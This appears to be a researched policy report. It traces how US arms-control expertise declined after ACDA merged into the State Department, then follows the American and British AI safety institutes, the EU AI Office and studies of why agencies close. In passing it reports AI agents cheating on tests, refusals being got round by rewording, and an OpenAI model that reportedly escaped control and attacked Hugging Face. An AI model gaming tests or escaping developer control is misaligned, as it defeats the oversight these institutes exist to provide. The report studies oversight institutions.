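Some offices lost more staff than others. The office that dealt with the NPT and the International Atomic Energy Agency lost nine of its 14 staff. State also cut its staff for strategic arms talks with Russia from 22 people in three offices to four people in one, which a senior official described to GAO as an example of streamlining. The cut was reasonable under a president who did not want long treaties, but it left few staff to work on them for a successor who did.

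### Did diplomats crowd out the technical experts?

Leon Ratz, working at Harvard's Belfer Center, studied the merger's results through case studies and wide-ranging interviews. In *Organizing for Arms Control* (2013), he concluded that the merger had weakened the government's analysis and decisions on arms control. Holum quotes his warning that State would lose much of its institutional memory through the "crowding out" of technical experts in the T bureaus.

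Ratz says part of the cause was that senior posts became fewer and went increasingly to Foreign Service officers, career diplomats who change jobs every few years. A chemist who had spent 20 years on nerve agents might then write talking points for a diplomat on a three-year posting. She would know more about the subject than her superior but could not expect to be promoted to that job. Holum thinks it is easier to teach an expert to negotiate than to teach a diplomat the subject in three years.

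GAO's figures support only part of this explanation. Between 2004 and 2008, the number of Foreign Service posts in the T bureaus fell. Higher-ranking Foreign Service posts fell from 14 to 12, while the total number of higher-ranking staff rose. By these figures, civil servants held more of the higher-ranking posts after the merger than before it.

Rust's account may explain the difference. He reports that State turned the leadership of ISN's offices for the NPT, the International Atomic Energy Agency, Iran and North Korea into Foreign Service positions. Diplomats could therefore have taken some of the most important jobs even as their total number fell.

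The vacancy rates imply that the number of civil servants at work fell from about 280 to about 255. Up to 2008, then, the bureaus probably lost more expertise through departures and unfilled jobs than through replacement by diplomats. Ratz was writing five years later, and this may have changed by then.

The bureaus were failing to keep diplomats as well as specialists. Diplomats had little reason to seek posts there. In 2004 and 2005, about 12 per cent of the Foreign Service officers in the Nonproliferation Bureau were promoted each year, compared with 40 per cent in the regional bureaus. Only two Foreign Service officers in ISN were promoted between 2006 and 2008. The Foreign Service Journal (2021) reported that Foreign Service posts in the T bureaus had dwindled, and that the Foreign Service needed to rebuild its "greatly diminished nuclear expert ranks".

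### From the 2010 changes to Rubio's plan

In 2010 the Obama administration moved several of ISN's offices into the verification bureau, which became the Bureau of Arms Control, Verification and Compliance. The State Department again had a bureau named for arms control, but the people who negotiated treaties now worked under the same assistant secretary as those who judged whether the United States could verify them. Senator Richard Lugar, the senior Republican on the Foreign Relations Committee, opposed the combination.

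Holum saw the same conflict of interest. An official who has spent two years on a treaty wants to sign it, and may be too easily satisfied that inspectors could detect cheating. The safeguard that Helms and Biden won in 2000 lasted ten years. Under the arrangement that replaced it, the most senior person who worked only on verification was a deputy assistant secretary.

The Foreign Service Journal judged that Donald Trump's first administration "particularly diminished" the bureau's role and staff. The bureau later changed its name again, to the Bureau of Arms Control, Deterrence, and Stability.

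On 22 April 2025 Marco Rubio, secretary of state in Trump's second term, announced a much larger reorganisation. He planned to cut the department's staff in the United States by 15 per cent and its bureaus and offices from 734 to 602, according to *State Reorganization to Merge Arms Control, Nonproliferation Offices* (Kimball, 2025). Arms control and non-proliferation would share one bureau and one assistant secretary. The under secretary would keep the Political-Military Affairs Bureau and also take charge of counterterrorism, narcotics and law enforcement, and a new bureau for emerging threats.

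By June 2025 the department was going ahead with the changes, though it had not completed them and Congress could still intervene. Current and former officials told Kimball that the merger would probably reduce the government's capacity for arms control. The under secretary would have more subjects to cover and fewer senior people to help.

Schwartz and Wier (2025), two former State Department officials, defend the reorganisation in Rubio's plan but criticise the staff cuts. They argue in *One Beneficial Idea in the Trump Administration's Plans* that the under secretary has always been too weak to stand up to the regional bureaus. Under the plan, the under secretary's office would have roughly twice as many staff and control much of the department's security aid. If a government wanted help against drug cartels, the under secretary could ask it to tighten its nuclear export controls in return.

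Schwartz and Wier also doubt that two bureaus are better than one. Both existing bureaus had offices for biological weapons and for multilateral nuclear affairs, and foreign diplomats found the division hard to understand. They think money and staff matter much more than the number of assistant secretaries. In their view, the main obstacle to new treaties is that Russia and China do not want to negotiate seriously.

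Their case for a stronger under secretary is persuasive but incomplete. ACDA's directors never had a bargaining tool as useful as security aid. But ACDA's director worked only on arms control, whereas an under secretary with five bureaus might be occupied with drug cartels and terrorism. He could win more arguments with the regional bureaus and still seldom raise arms control. Kimball and the two defenders could all be right, because the plan might strengthen the office but weaken its work on arms control.

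### Structure or presidential policy

Rust preferred an independent ACDA, but he told ADST that the administration's policy and the director's ability to work with the secretary of state mattered more than where the experts worked. Some evidence exists to test this view, because the bureaus stayed the same through changes of president and also changed under some presidents who still wanted treaties.

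The first six years after the merger support Rust's view. Holum reported in March 1999 that, under Albright, he had sometimes openly disagreed with her and that the process worked very well. Bolton later took over nearly the same bureaus and the same written rights that Holum had used, but under him the bureaus spent their time fighting one another. The difference must therefore have come mainly from the people in charge and the policy they served.

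Obama's first term also suggests that a president who wanted an arms control agreement could get one without ACDA or anything much like it. Most of the safeguards were gone by then, yet his administration negotiated New START, a treaty with Russia limiting long-range nuclear weapons.

Even friendly presidents did not repair the damage. Holum praises Obama's team but concludes that it left "the central deficiencies" alone. Schwartz and Wier give a later example from the last days of Joe Biden's administration, which removed three Indian nuclear organisations from an export control list although India had not opened them to international inspection. They believe a stronger under secretary might have prevented this.

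Graham argued that structure determines whether arms control can recover after a hostile president leaves. Iklé could rebuild ACDA in the 1970s because the agency still existed. Graham warned that inside the State Department, arms control might disappear altogether and be very hard to revive.

The law complicates his argument. Holum wrote in 2013 that the 1999 plan "still exists in law, if not in life", so Obama could have revived the under secretary's rights without asking Congress. But there was no longer an organisation with a reason to insist on them. ACDA had its own budget, lawyers and legal duties, and its director had to defend them before Congress every year. An under secretary who pressed for a separate vote would be challenging the secretary of state, who ran his department.

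Presidential policy explains the sudden decline after 2001 better than the department's structure does, but the merger helps to explain why so little came back. The evidence for the merger's role is weaker, because Graham, Rust and Holum all worked at ACDA and fewer treaties were on offer after 2010 however State was organised.

### Proposals for a new agency

In May 2008, Graham told a Senate subcommittee that the best solution was for Congress to re-establish an independent agency. Alternatively, he said, Congress could write the 1998 safeguards into law, with separate bureaus, leadership of the interagency groups and a seat at the National Security Council.

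A task force of former officials gave the same subcommittee a report drafted by Wulf, Rust and Ward (2008). James Goodby took part in the task force's discussions, and Holum commented on drafts. The Foreign Service Journal (2009) gave ACDA "little chance" of returning and focused on improving State, starting with better careers for civil servants. It described the task force's recommendations as similar but more extensive. State could offer better careers without a new agency, and doing so would address the vacancies that GAO found.

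Ratz recommended an independent, specialised agency. Holum had lost faith in the 1999 plan because he did not expect State to start respecting civil servants and specialised missions. But he doubted anyone could rebuild ACDA as it had been. He preferred a small independent agency that would rely on State or another department for administration but have protected funding, so that its host could not "starve it into submission". It would have its own relations with Congress, and a senior presidential assistant might lead it from the White House.

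Holum's design would avoid the cost of rebuilding a personnel office and a payroll. Putting its head in the White House is riskier, and Holum cites Stassen's experience under Eisenhower as a warning against relying on a single adviser.

A new agency would also need protection from directors like Bolton. Graham wanted Congress to insist on nominees who knew arms control and supported it. The Senate already had this power in Bush's first term, and by late 2002 it had confirmed all three of his choices to run the arms control, non-proliferation and verification bureaus.

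## How AI safety institutes were set up and what happened when their sponsors changed

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. Britain and the United States each announced one in November 2023, around the time of an international summit on AI at Bletchley Park in England. Each government put its institute inside an existing department without passing a law to create it, whereas ACDA had a statute that only Congress could repeal.

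The institutes' most distinctive work is testing models before companies release them. A model may refuse to write a program for breaking into a bank's computers, but a user may find wording that gets round the refusal. Testers therefore want a version with its safeguards weakened or removed, to measure what the model could do if the safeguards failed. Only the developer can supply that version, and neither American federal law nor British law requires it to do so. An institute needs the companies' consent as well as a political sponsor's support.

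### The American institute under Biden

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on safe and trustworthy AI, on 30 October 2023. AGORA's database entry, *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, classes the order as applying mainly to the government, not to private companies. Within days the Commerce Department announced the AI Safety Institute, to be housed in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the department's laboratory for measurement and technical standards. According to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*, the institute was to assess AI risks, publish safety benchmarks and run a consortium of outside organisations.

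Elizabeth Kelly became the first director of the US AI Safety Institute in February 2024. According to an unofficial wiki, EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*, the institute's first budget was $10 million and its consortium had more than 280 members by December.

NIST cannot license or fine AI companies. This probably made it easier for OpenAI and Anthropic to agree, in August 2024, to let the institute test their models before and after release. It also meant that a company could ignore what the testers found. In November and December the American and British institutes published joint tests of two new models, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

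### The renaming of June 2025

Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, according to the notes in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*. The institute stayed open, though Kelly left in February. As a unit of NIST, which is part of the Commerce Department, it could keep working without the order that had prompted it. But the same arrangement left the new commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, free to change the institute's name and purpose without asking Congress.

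On 3 June Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards". It was an odd complaint about an institute whose standards were voluntary. He then gave CAISI six tasks:

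- help NIST write guidelines, and help industry write voluntary standards, for making AI systems more secure;
- sign voluntary agreements with companies and lead unclassified tests for risks to national security;
- compare American AI systems with those of rival countries, and track how widely people adopt foreign systems;
- look for hidden weaknesses in rivals' systems, such as backdoors, which are secret ways for an outsider to take control;
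- work on testing methods with the defence, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies;
- defend American companies against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments.

Investing News Network saw the change as a loss of mission. It said the government had replaced an institute meant to make AI transparent, robust and reliable with one meant to help American companies win. The task list gives this reading some support, since two of the six tasks concern rival countries' systems and the last makes CAISI an advocate for the companies whose models it tests.

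Lutnick also told CAISI to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. He did not mention the risk that an AI system might escape its developers' control. His examples did not rule out work on that risk, but it is hard to demonstrate before it happens.

CAISI may instead have changed its vocabulary to suit a new administration and kept its technical work. The second task on Lutnick's list is close to what the institute had been doing under Biden. A year later, Transformer's article *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* cited two people familiar with the centre who said it was still testing models and doing research as it always had. Paul Christiano, who once led work at OpenAI on making models behave as intended, was still its head of AI safety, and many people thought it had some of the best technical staff in Washington.

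The second reading fits the evidence better for the year after June 2025. CAISI's statement of purpose changed a great deal, but it kept the same tests, the same parent organisation and at least one of its most senior specialists. Its stated mission was narrower, however, and in 2026 the White House began to restrict what CAISI could do with its findings.

### More testing agreements and less influence

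In May 2026 CAISI's access to models seemed to be growing. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May, and said that CAISI had renegotiated its earlier agreements to match the new administration's instructions. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced models that were still unreleased. Developers often supplied versions with reduced safeguards or none. The agreements also allowed tests in classified settings, and experts from other agencies could take part.

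Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change for a White House that had put rapid innovation first. But Transformer reports that in the same month the Commerce Department removed a section of its website about the three agreements and did not explain why.

The trouble had begun in April, when CAISI hired Collin Burns, a respected former Anthropic researcher, as director and the White House forced him out after four days. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that the White House acted after realising he had worked for Anthropic. Transformer attributes the removal partly to the administration's hostility to the company. Burns lost the job because of his experience at a leading AI company, which is one of the best qualifications for testing its models.

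Chris Fall, who had served in the Energy Department during Trump's first term, became CAISI's director later in April and left in July. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, then became acting head (Bennet 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). CAISI still had no permanent leader in early November.

The government made its biggest decisions about AI models that summer with little help from CAISI. It imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, and delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The Commerce Department, CAISI's parent, formally made the decision on Anthropic's models, but Transformer describes it as the outcome of a struggle among people close to the president, including the White House chief of staff, the treasury secretary, Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks and several business leaders. Fall was reportedly briefed on what the Anthropic model could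 do, and his office seems to have tested it days before it went offline, but the results apparently had little effect.

President Trump's order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave other agencies the lead on one of CAISI's main subjects. It directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency to create a classified process for measuring how well AI models can attack computer systems. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A company may choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order rules out any compulsory licence.

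Trump's order does not mention CAISI, and it gives NIST's director a consulting role, through the commerce secretary. A reasonable argument for this is that the NSA has secret knowledge of computer attacks that a civilian laboratory lacks. CAISI could still test for biological and chemical dangers, which the order does not cover.

Also in June, according to Transformer, the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. Members of Congress began asking about this in August. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) overstated the ban when it reported on 8 November that the centre had stopped publishing its research. The centre's official page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June, and a research article on how AI agents cheat in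 tests, so the ban must have started late in June or allowed exceptions.

An exception for Chinese models would mean that CAISI could tell the public about weaknesses in foreign systems while withholding those in American companies' systems. One assessment is not enough to prove such a policy, although CAISI had also evaluated another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, in April, according to NIST's news list.

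### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord on AI safety at the White House. He had also ordered the executive branch to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" wherever the law allowed. The new term covers the same technology, according to Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*. By mid-October CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its six tasks stayed almost word for word as Lutnick had written them in 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". This second renaming was part of a government-wide change, so it is poor evidence of what the administration thought of the centre.

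The accord mattered more because of who would do the checking. The White House met the signatories on 3 December and set dates for their promises, as CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports:

| Deadline | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for controls that keep models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways |
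| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent committee of the board review compliance |

Each company chooses and pays its own auditor, and CAISSI has no part in any of these steps. The Associated Press notes that AI companies can limit what outside evaluators see and can stop using them. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology group, asked what role government testing would play if the largest companies set up their own evaluations or hired someone else to do them. As of early November, the administration had not said how it would monitor the companies' promises.

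That job may go to the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that Trump created in October under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to recommend how the government should handle AI. Gold (2026) reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* that the task force would commission a study of AI risks from the president's council of science and technology advisers. The study will cover three kinds of risk: those to cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, those from biology and other technology with both civilian and military uses, and those involving control of the models. CAISI already tests for the first two.

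The task force also gave other officials work that CAISSI might have done. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reported that Clayton and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, would run a working group on the accord. Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon, would build a system for companies to report break-ins and other incidents to the government. CAISSI has since published advice on preparing for and responding to incidents during training and testing, but companies will report incidents through Michael's system.

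According to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026), Clayton may also let the industry set up its own body to write safety and security standards. That body's work would compete directly with the first task on Lutnick's list.

The administration wanted some of CAISSI's staff, however. On 12 October CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reported that three senior officials would move to the White House and answer to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's chief science official. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department and said CAISSI's leaders needed to be closer to the decisions. Six months earlier, around the time Burns lost his job, Lutnick had reportedly invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that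 CAISSI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

Supporters of the move thought it could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. This was a serious argument because CAISI's tests had apparently made little difference that summer. Critics feared that the White House might alter or suppress findings that embarrassed the industry. Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, added that putting intelligence and defence officials in charge would favour secrecy over consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

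If a tester finds that a popular model can help someone make a pathogen, an official who works near the president can raise the alarm the same afternoon. But the same official may find it harder to publish the result if the president has just praised the company. The June ban on publication came before the planned transfer, so being inside NIST had not protected the centre from this kind of pressure.

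So far the accord and the task force have moved more work away from CAISSI than towards it. This could change in February, because the task force's charter allows the administration to extend its work or transfer it elsewhere, as TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* notes. CAISSI would be an obvious place to send that work, since it already has testers and agreements with the companies.

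### Ten million dollars and a bill

Congress gave CAISI $10 million in fiscal year 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The budget was one of the few things that did not change when Trump replaced Biden. It covered less of the work each year because the models became more capable and there were more companies to deal with.

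If a specialist costs the government $250,000 a year, including benefits and office space, $10 million pays for 40 people and leaves nothing for computers. Kratsios told a House committee in July 2026 that CAISI could "certainly benefit from more resources". He said the people it needed could easily earn more in private companies, and that he hoped to attract them for short "tours of duty".

Testing was also becoming harder. Many companies now sell AI agents, which carry out a long series of actions without waiting for instructions. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on AI evaluation, told the Associated Press that older tests looked only at the result, such as whether an agent had booked the right flight. But an agent might book the right flight and still make a huge mistake along the way. Testers have to examine every step to find such mistakes, which takes far more work than checking the result.

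In 2024, committees in both houses approved bills to put the institute into law, but Congress passed neither. Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, tried again with H.R. 9363, which the House Science Committee approved unanimously on 25 June 2026, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports. The bill would make CAISI a permanent part of NIST and provide $20 million a year.

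Obernolte thought the centre would eventually need about $100 million. He offered an amendment for that amount and then withdrew it, saying that nobody could yet know the right figure. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have supported it. OpenAI, whose models CAISI tests, has also asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

In July Obernolte made a new argument for CAISI. OpenAI had just disclosed that one of its models had gone out of control and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software. He told the committee that this showed how urgent CAISI's mission was. Lutnick's list of examples had left out this danger.

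The bill still needed the votes of the full House and the Senate. If it passed, a commerce secretary could no longer close the centre simply by announcing it. But creating and funding the centre by law would not by itself require companies to hand over their models or the president to read the results.

### The British institute under two governments

The British institute began as a taskforce that Rishi Sunak's Conservative government announced in April 2023 with £100 million in funding. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became its chair in June and reported to the prime minister as well as the technology secretary. At the Bletchley Park summit in November, Sunak turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute. It was part of an ordinary ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.

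Sunak lost the July 2024 election to Keir Starmer's Labour Party. The new government was looking for savings, and in August it dropped £1.3 billion of computing projects that its predecessor had promised, but it kept the institute. Labour had campaigned on tighter rules for the companies that make the most powerful models, and any such rules would require people who could test those models.

In February 2025 Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (AISI). He said it would focus on serious threats such as cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and crime, and would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. The institute also gained a criminal misuse team, which it ran with the Home Office, the interior ministry.

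People who worried about discrimination by AI systems could fairly call this a loss of mission, because the government had publicly removed that subject from the institute's work. For those who cared mainly about dangerous capabilities, the new name described work the institute was already doing. The name also sounded better to a government that wanted to attract AI investment.

The British institute has since done much better than the American one in both funding and staff. Transformer puts its budget at almost six times CAISI's, or nearly $60 million a year, while the Associated Press's comparison implies about $80 million. Even the lower figure is about three times what Obernolte's bill would provide. Transformer also reports that the British institute has more than three times as many staff as CAISI.

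That money helped pay for AISI's work on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable. Companies often release a model with a system card, a document describing the model's abilities and how people tested it. Transformer found that Anthropic's card for Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities discovered by AISI and none by CAISI. The same was true of OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6. Companies can fix weaknesses that testers report, so these findings may have made the models safer.

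The comparison is slightly unfair to CAISI, because it may have given its results to the companies in confidence or found problems in classified tests that nobody can publish. Still, Transformer says that AISI routinely finds weaknesses that other government agencies overlook, and a larger staff would help explain why.

AISI's officials are also close to the rest of the British government. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is the prime minister's AI adviser. In September 2025 a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the communications intelligence agency, became AISI's interim director. The institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre and gives advice that regulators use, although it cannot regulate anyone. In Washington, by contrast, CAISI's director had a briefing on Mythos while people with better access to the president decided what to do about it.

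No statute protects any of this. In November 2024 Kyle promised a law that would turn the institute into an independent body and make the companies' voluntary testing agreements binding, but no such law has followed. A future technology secretary could rename the institute again, cut its budget or merge it with another part of the ministry, and a prime minister could choose a different adviser.

The British institute also depends on American companies for most of the models it needs to test, and therefore on the American government. Because that government can put export controls on Mythos, it could in principle stop Anthropic from sharing a later model with British testers. So far the British and American institutes have continued to cooperate. They have an agreement to share research and tests, and NIST's news list includes a recent joint exercise.

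| | American institute | British institute |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Changed in 2025 and 2026 | Changed in 2025 |
| Mission | Changed from AI risks in general to national security and competition with rivals | Narrowed to security and crime |
| Parent body | NIST throughout, with three senior officials due to move to the White House | The same ministry throughout |
| Staff | Some senior specialists stayed; two directors left in 2026 and no permanent successor followed | An interim director since September 2025; more than three times the American staff |
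| Money | $10 million a year under both presidents | About six to eight times the American budget |
| Access to models | Continued, and grew in May 2026 | Continued |
| Publication | Restricted from June 2026 | Findings appear in companies' system cards |
| Legal basis | No law of its own; a bill has passed one House committee | No law of its own |

We can learn little from the new names about how the institutes fared. Both governments dropped the word "safety" within four months of each other, and the institutes' international network dropped it too. The British institute became more influential afterwards, while the American one lost a director after four days and then much of its freedom to publish. The case that CAISI has lost its mission is stronger for 2026 than for 2025 and rests more on those events than on Lutnick's statement, but testing continued even then.

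### The European AI Office

The European Union chose to give its experts legal powers. The European Commission, the EU's executive, set up an internal AI Office in early 2024 to help enforce the AI Act, passed that year. The Act lets the Commission demand documents from companies that make general-purpose AI models, and test the models itself. If a model poses a serious risk, the Commission can order the company to reduce the risk or take the model off the European market. Fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers took effect in August 2026.

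If a company stopped cooperating with CAISSI or AISI, the testers could do little except tell their ministers. The European Commission could order the company to provide access and fine it for refusing. To hire scientists who can carry out the tests, the AI Office still has to compete with the companies that outbid CAISI. A new Commission could also enforce the Act timidly, but it could not remove the companies' duties without persuading the European Parliament and the member states' governments to change the law.

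## What predicts whether an expert agency outlives its sponsors

The European AI Office is backed by a law, unlike the American and British institutes. ACDA was also backed by a law but still closed. Since the 1970s, political scientists have counted how many government agencies close and studied what the survivors have in common. Their work gives some idea of how much a statute protects an agency and what else keeps it open.

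### Counting agencies that have disappeared

Agencies looked very durable when Kaufman (1976), in *Are Government Organizations Immortal?*, compared those inside American executive departments in 1923 with those that existed in 1973. Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, reports his result as 27 deaths among 421 agencies, or about 6 per cent, while Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen (2010), in *The Life and Death of Public Organizations*, report that 15 per cent of the agencies that existed in 1923 had gone by 1973. Both figures can be right if most of the 421 agencies opened after 1923, since 27 is 15 per cent of about 180.

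Lewis objected that this method misses many closures, because an agency that opened in 1933 and closed in 1943 would not appear in either of the years Kaufman compared. Boin and colleagues looked at 63 agencies founded in Franklin Roosevelt's first term, between 1933 and 1936, and found that 54 per cent lasted no more than 12 years. Kaufman's comparison would have missed all of those closures.

Lewis instead used the United States Government Manual, an official directory with an appendix listing agencies that have ended. He followed 426 agencies created between 1946 and 1997, leaving out purely advisory bodies and small offices. By the end of 1997, 251 of them had ended. He gives this as 62 per cent, but 251 of 426 is 59 per cent, the figure in The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*.

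His data cover 6,550 years of agency life in total, so agencies ended at a rate of just under 4 per cent a year. If every agency faced that risk every year, fewer than a quarter would last as long as ACDA did. Real risks vary with an agency's age and type, but by this rough measure ACDA had a long life.

To find out what raises the risk, Lewis estimated a hazard rate, which is the chance that an agency will end in a given year if it has not ended already. His model works out by how much each circumstance multiplies that chance:

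- Agencies that Congress created by law were about half as likely to end as those created by executive action.
- A president from a different party than the one in office at the founding raised the risk by about 67 per cent.
- The risk roughly doubled when one party held both the White House and Congress, because an agency's defenders then had less chance of controlling either.
- When one party's full control of the government gave way to the other's, the risk more than tripled.

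These estimates fit the American AI institute's position in 2025 quite well. It opened under Biden, when the parties split control of Congress. When Trump returned, his party controlled both houses. A hostile president and a unified government together multiply the yearly risk by about 3.3 (1.67 times 2), and the institute had no statute to reduce it. It stayed open, but an agency can survive several years of high risk by luck.

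ACDA fits Lewis's model less well. Clinton was a Democrat, like Kennedy, who had created the agency, and Republicans controlled Congress when Clinton signed the law that closed it, so the model would have put it at fairly low risk. The model measures party control and cannot account for a president who trades away an agency he once defended. Similarly, Boin and colleagues found that 83 per cent of the New Deal agencies that ended did so under a Democratic president and Congress, the same party that had created them.

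British evidence also suggests that a change of leader can endanger an agency even without a change of party. *The Politics of Agency Death* followed British executive agencies from 1989 to 2012. These agencies carry out government work at some distance from ministers. Ministers tended to close agencies that earlier ministers had created, especially those that got a lot of media attention. Agencies that missed their performance targets were no more likely to close than those that met them. AISI is part of a ministry and not an executive agency, but its good technical work may protect it less than its supporters would expect.

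### What counts as a death

Governments rarely stop doing a job altogether. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, it gave the commission's remaining duties to a new board in the Department of Transportation. Researchers disagree about whether to count such a change as the end of an agency or as a move.

Kuipers, Yesilkagit and Carroll (2017), in *Coming to Terms with Termination of Public Organizations*, reviewed 12 studies and traced much of the disagreement to what each researcher wanted to explain. Researchers interested in political control count even a change of name as a termination, because a politician decided on it. Greasley and Hanretty, for example, treat renaming as the end of one agency and the start of another. Researchers interested in organisations see a new name as a way of adapting, and count a termination only when the organisation itself disappears.

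The choice affects how each study would treat ACDA's merger and the renaming of the American AI institute:

| Study | What ends an agency | ACDA's merger in 1999 | The institute's renaming in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaufman | Losing the boundary that separates it from other organisations | Death | Survival |
| Lewis | Abolition with all its functions, or a change of name, location and function together | Probably death | Survival |
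| Boin and colleagues | Abolition, a merger or a split | Death | Survival |
| Greasley and Hanretty | Abolition, a merger or a new name | Death | Death |

Lewis does not count an agency as terminated if it moves whole into a larger one, which leaves some doubt about how his rule applies to ACDA. ACDA's people and functions moved to the State Department, but State divided them among bureaus and combined them with staff from its own Politico-Military Bureau, which looks more like termination than transfer. However, his data stop in December 1997, when ACDA was still open, so it counts as surviving in his study.

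Differences in how studies define an agency's death also help explain why published death rates vary so much. Kuipers, Yesilkagit and Carroll (2017), in *Organizational Demography*, compare 11 studies in which between 37 and 75 per cent of agencies ended. They suggest that researchers separately record each change to an agency's name, parent body or legal status, instead of asking whether the agency is dead. This would suit the American institute, whose name and mission have changed although it still tests models.

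### The opponents who help write the law

In 1989 the political scientist Terry Moe explained how an agency could have a secure legal position and still work badly. Passing an American law takes so many votes that an agency's supporters usually have to bargain with opponents who would prefer no agency at all. The opponents use the bargain to weaken the agency by asking for slow procedures, giving rival bodies a say in its decisions and leaving openings for later politicians to interfere. The supporters know that they may lose the next election, so they add detailed rules to constrain future governments, and these rules can make the agency even clumsier.

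Congress gave ACDA a permanent place in law, but it also put the director under the secretary of state and required slow background checks. These terms made it easier for others to overrule the agency.

The American AI institute could face the same problem. The bill to make it a permanent part of NIST still needs votes in both houses, and any member whose vote is needed could ask for limits on what the institute tests or publishes. The bill's supporters would then have to decide whether to accept a weaker institute in order to give it a basis in statute.

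Lewis argues that if agencies end as often as he found, their founders cannot protect them very well through clever design. Boin and colleagues agree that no combination of features guarantees survival. They see an advantage in this, because an agency that no elected government could close would have little reason to respond to what voters want.

### The Office of Technology Assessment

After Republicans won control of Congress in November 1994, they wanted to close other expert bodies besides ACDA. They dismantled the Bureau of Mines within three months, and more than 1,200 people lost their jobs. They ended the National Biological Service as a separate agency but moved most of its staff to the Geological Survey, which they had also wanted to close but which survived. They also stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which Congress had created in 1972 to study scientific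 and technical questions for its committees.

OTA had stronger formal protections than ACDA. A board of six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties, supervised it and chose its director for a six-year term, so no president could appoint a sceptic to lead it, as Nixon did at ACDA.

None of this helped when Congress decided the budget. Helms needed a new law to abolish ACDA in 1995, and 45 senators blocked it by refusing to end debate. OTA's opponents left the office out of the bill that funded Congress, which spared them from having to repeal the 1972 law. Senators who wanted to save OTA would have had to hold up the rest of that bill's funding. ACDA also had a president still willing to defend it that year, while OTA worked only for Congress, so no department or White House official had much reason to fight for it.

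Lewis's measure of party change also fits OTA poorly. It counts Clinton as a hostile president because Nixon was president when OTA was created in 1972, but the threat to OTA came from Congress. A sponsor's party matters less than whether the sponsor controls something the agency needs, which for OTA was a single line in the budget.

### Six factors and four agencies

These studies and cases suggest six things that could help an expert agency outlast its founders, though the evidence is much better for some than for others.

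- A statute. Lewis found that it halved the risk, but in the comparison by Kuipers and colleagues only three of the six studies that tested it found a benefit. New Deal agencies created by law lasted 37 years on average and the others 23, but the difference was not statistically significant once Boin and colleagues took other features into account.
- A location outside the ordinary departments. Three of four studies found that it helped. In the fourth, Boin and colleagues found that independence put New Deal agencies at greater risk for about five and a half years and protected them afterwards.
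- Limits on who controls appointments. Lewis's later work, as Boin and colleagues summarise it, found a lower risk for agencies whose heads served fixed terms and whose law limited how many appointees one party could have.
- Sponsors in more than one party or branch of government. The main evidence is Lewis's finding that agencies were safer when the parties shared power.
- A constituency outside government. This rests on individual cases. The Bureau of Agricultural Economics, for example, annoyed members of Congress with unwelcome forecasts of cotton prices, and the country's conservative farm lobby opposed it too. Eisenhower's agriculture secretary abolished it.
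- A product that other departments need. None of these studies measured this. ACDA's history suggests it, since the agency lost ground as other departments hired their own arms control experts.

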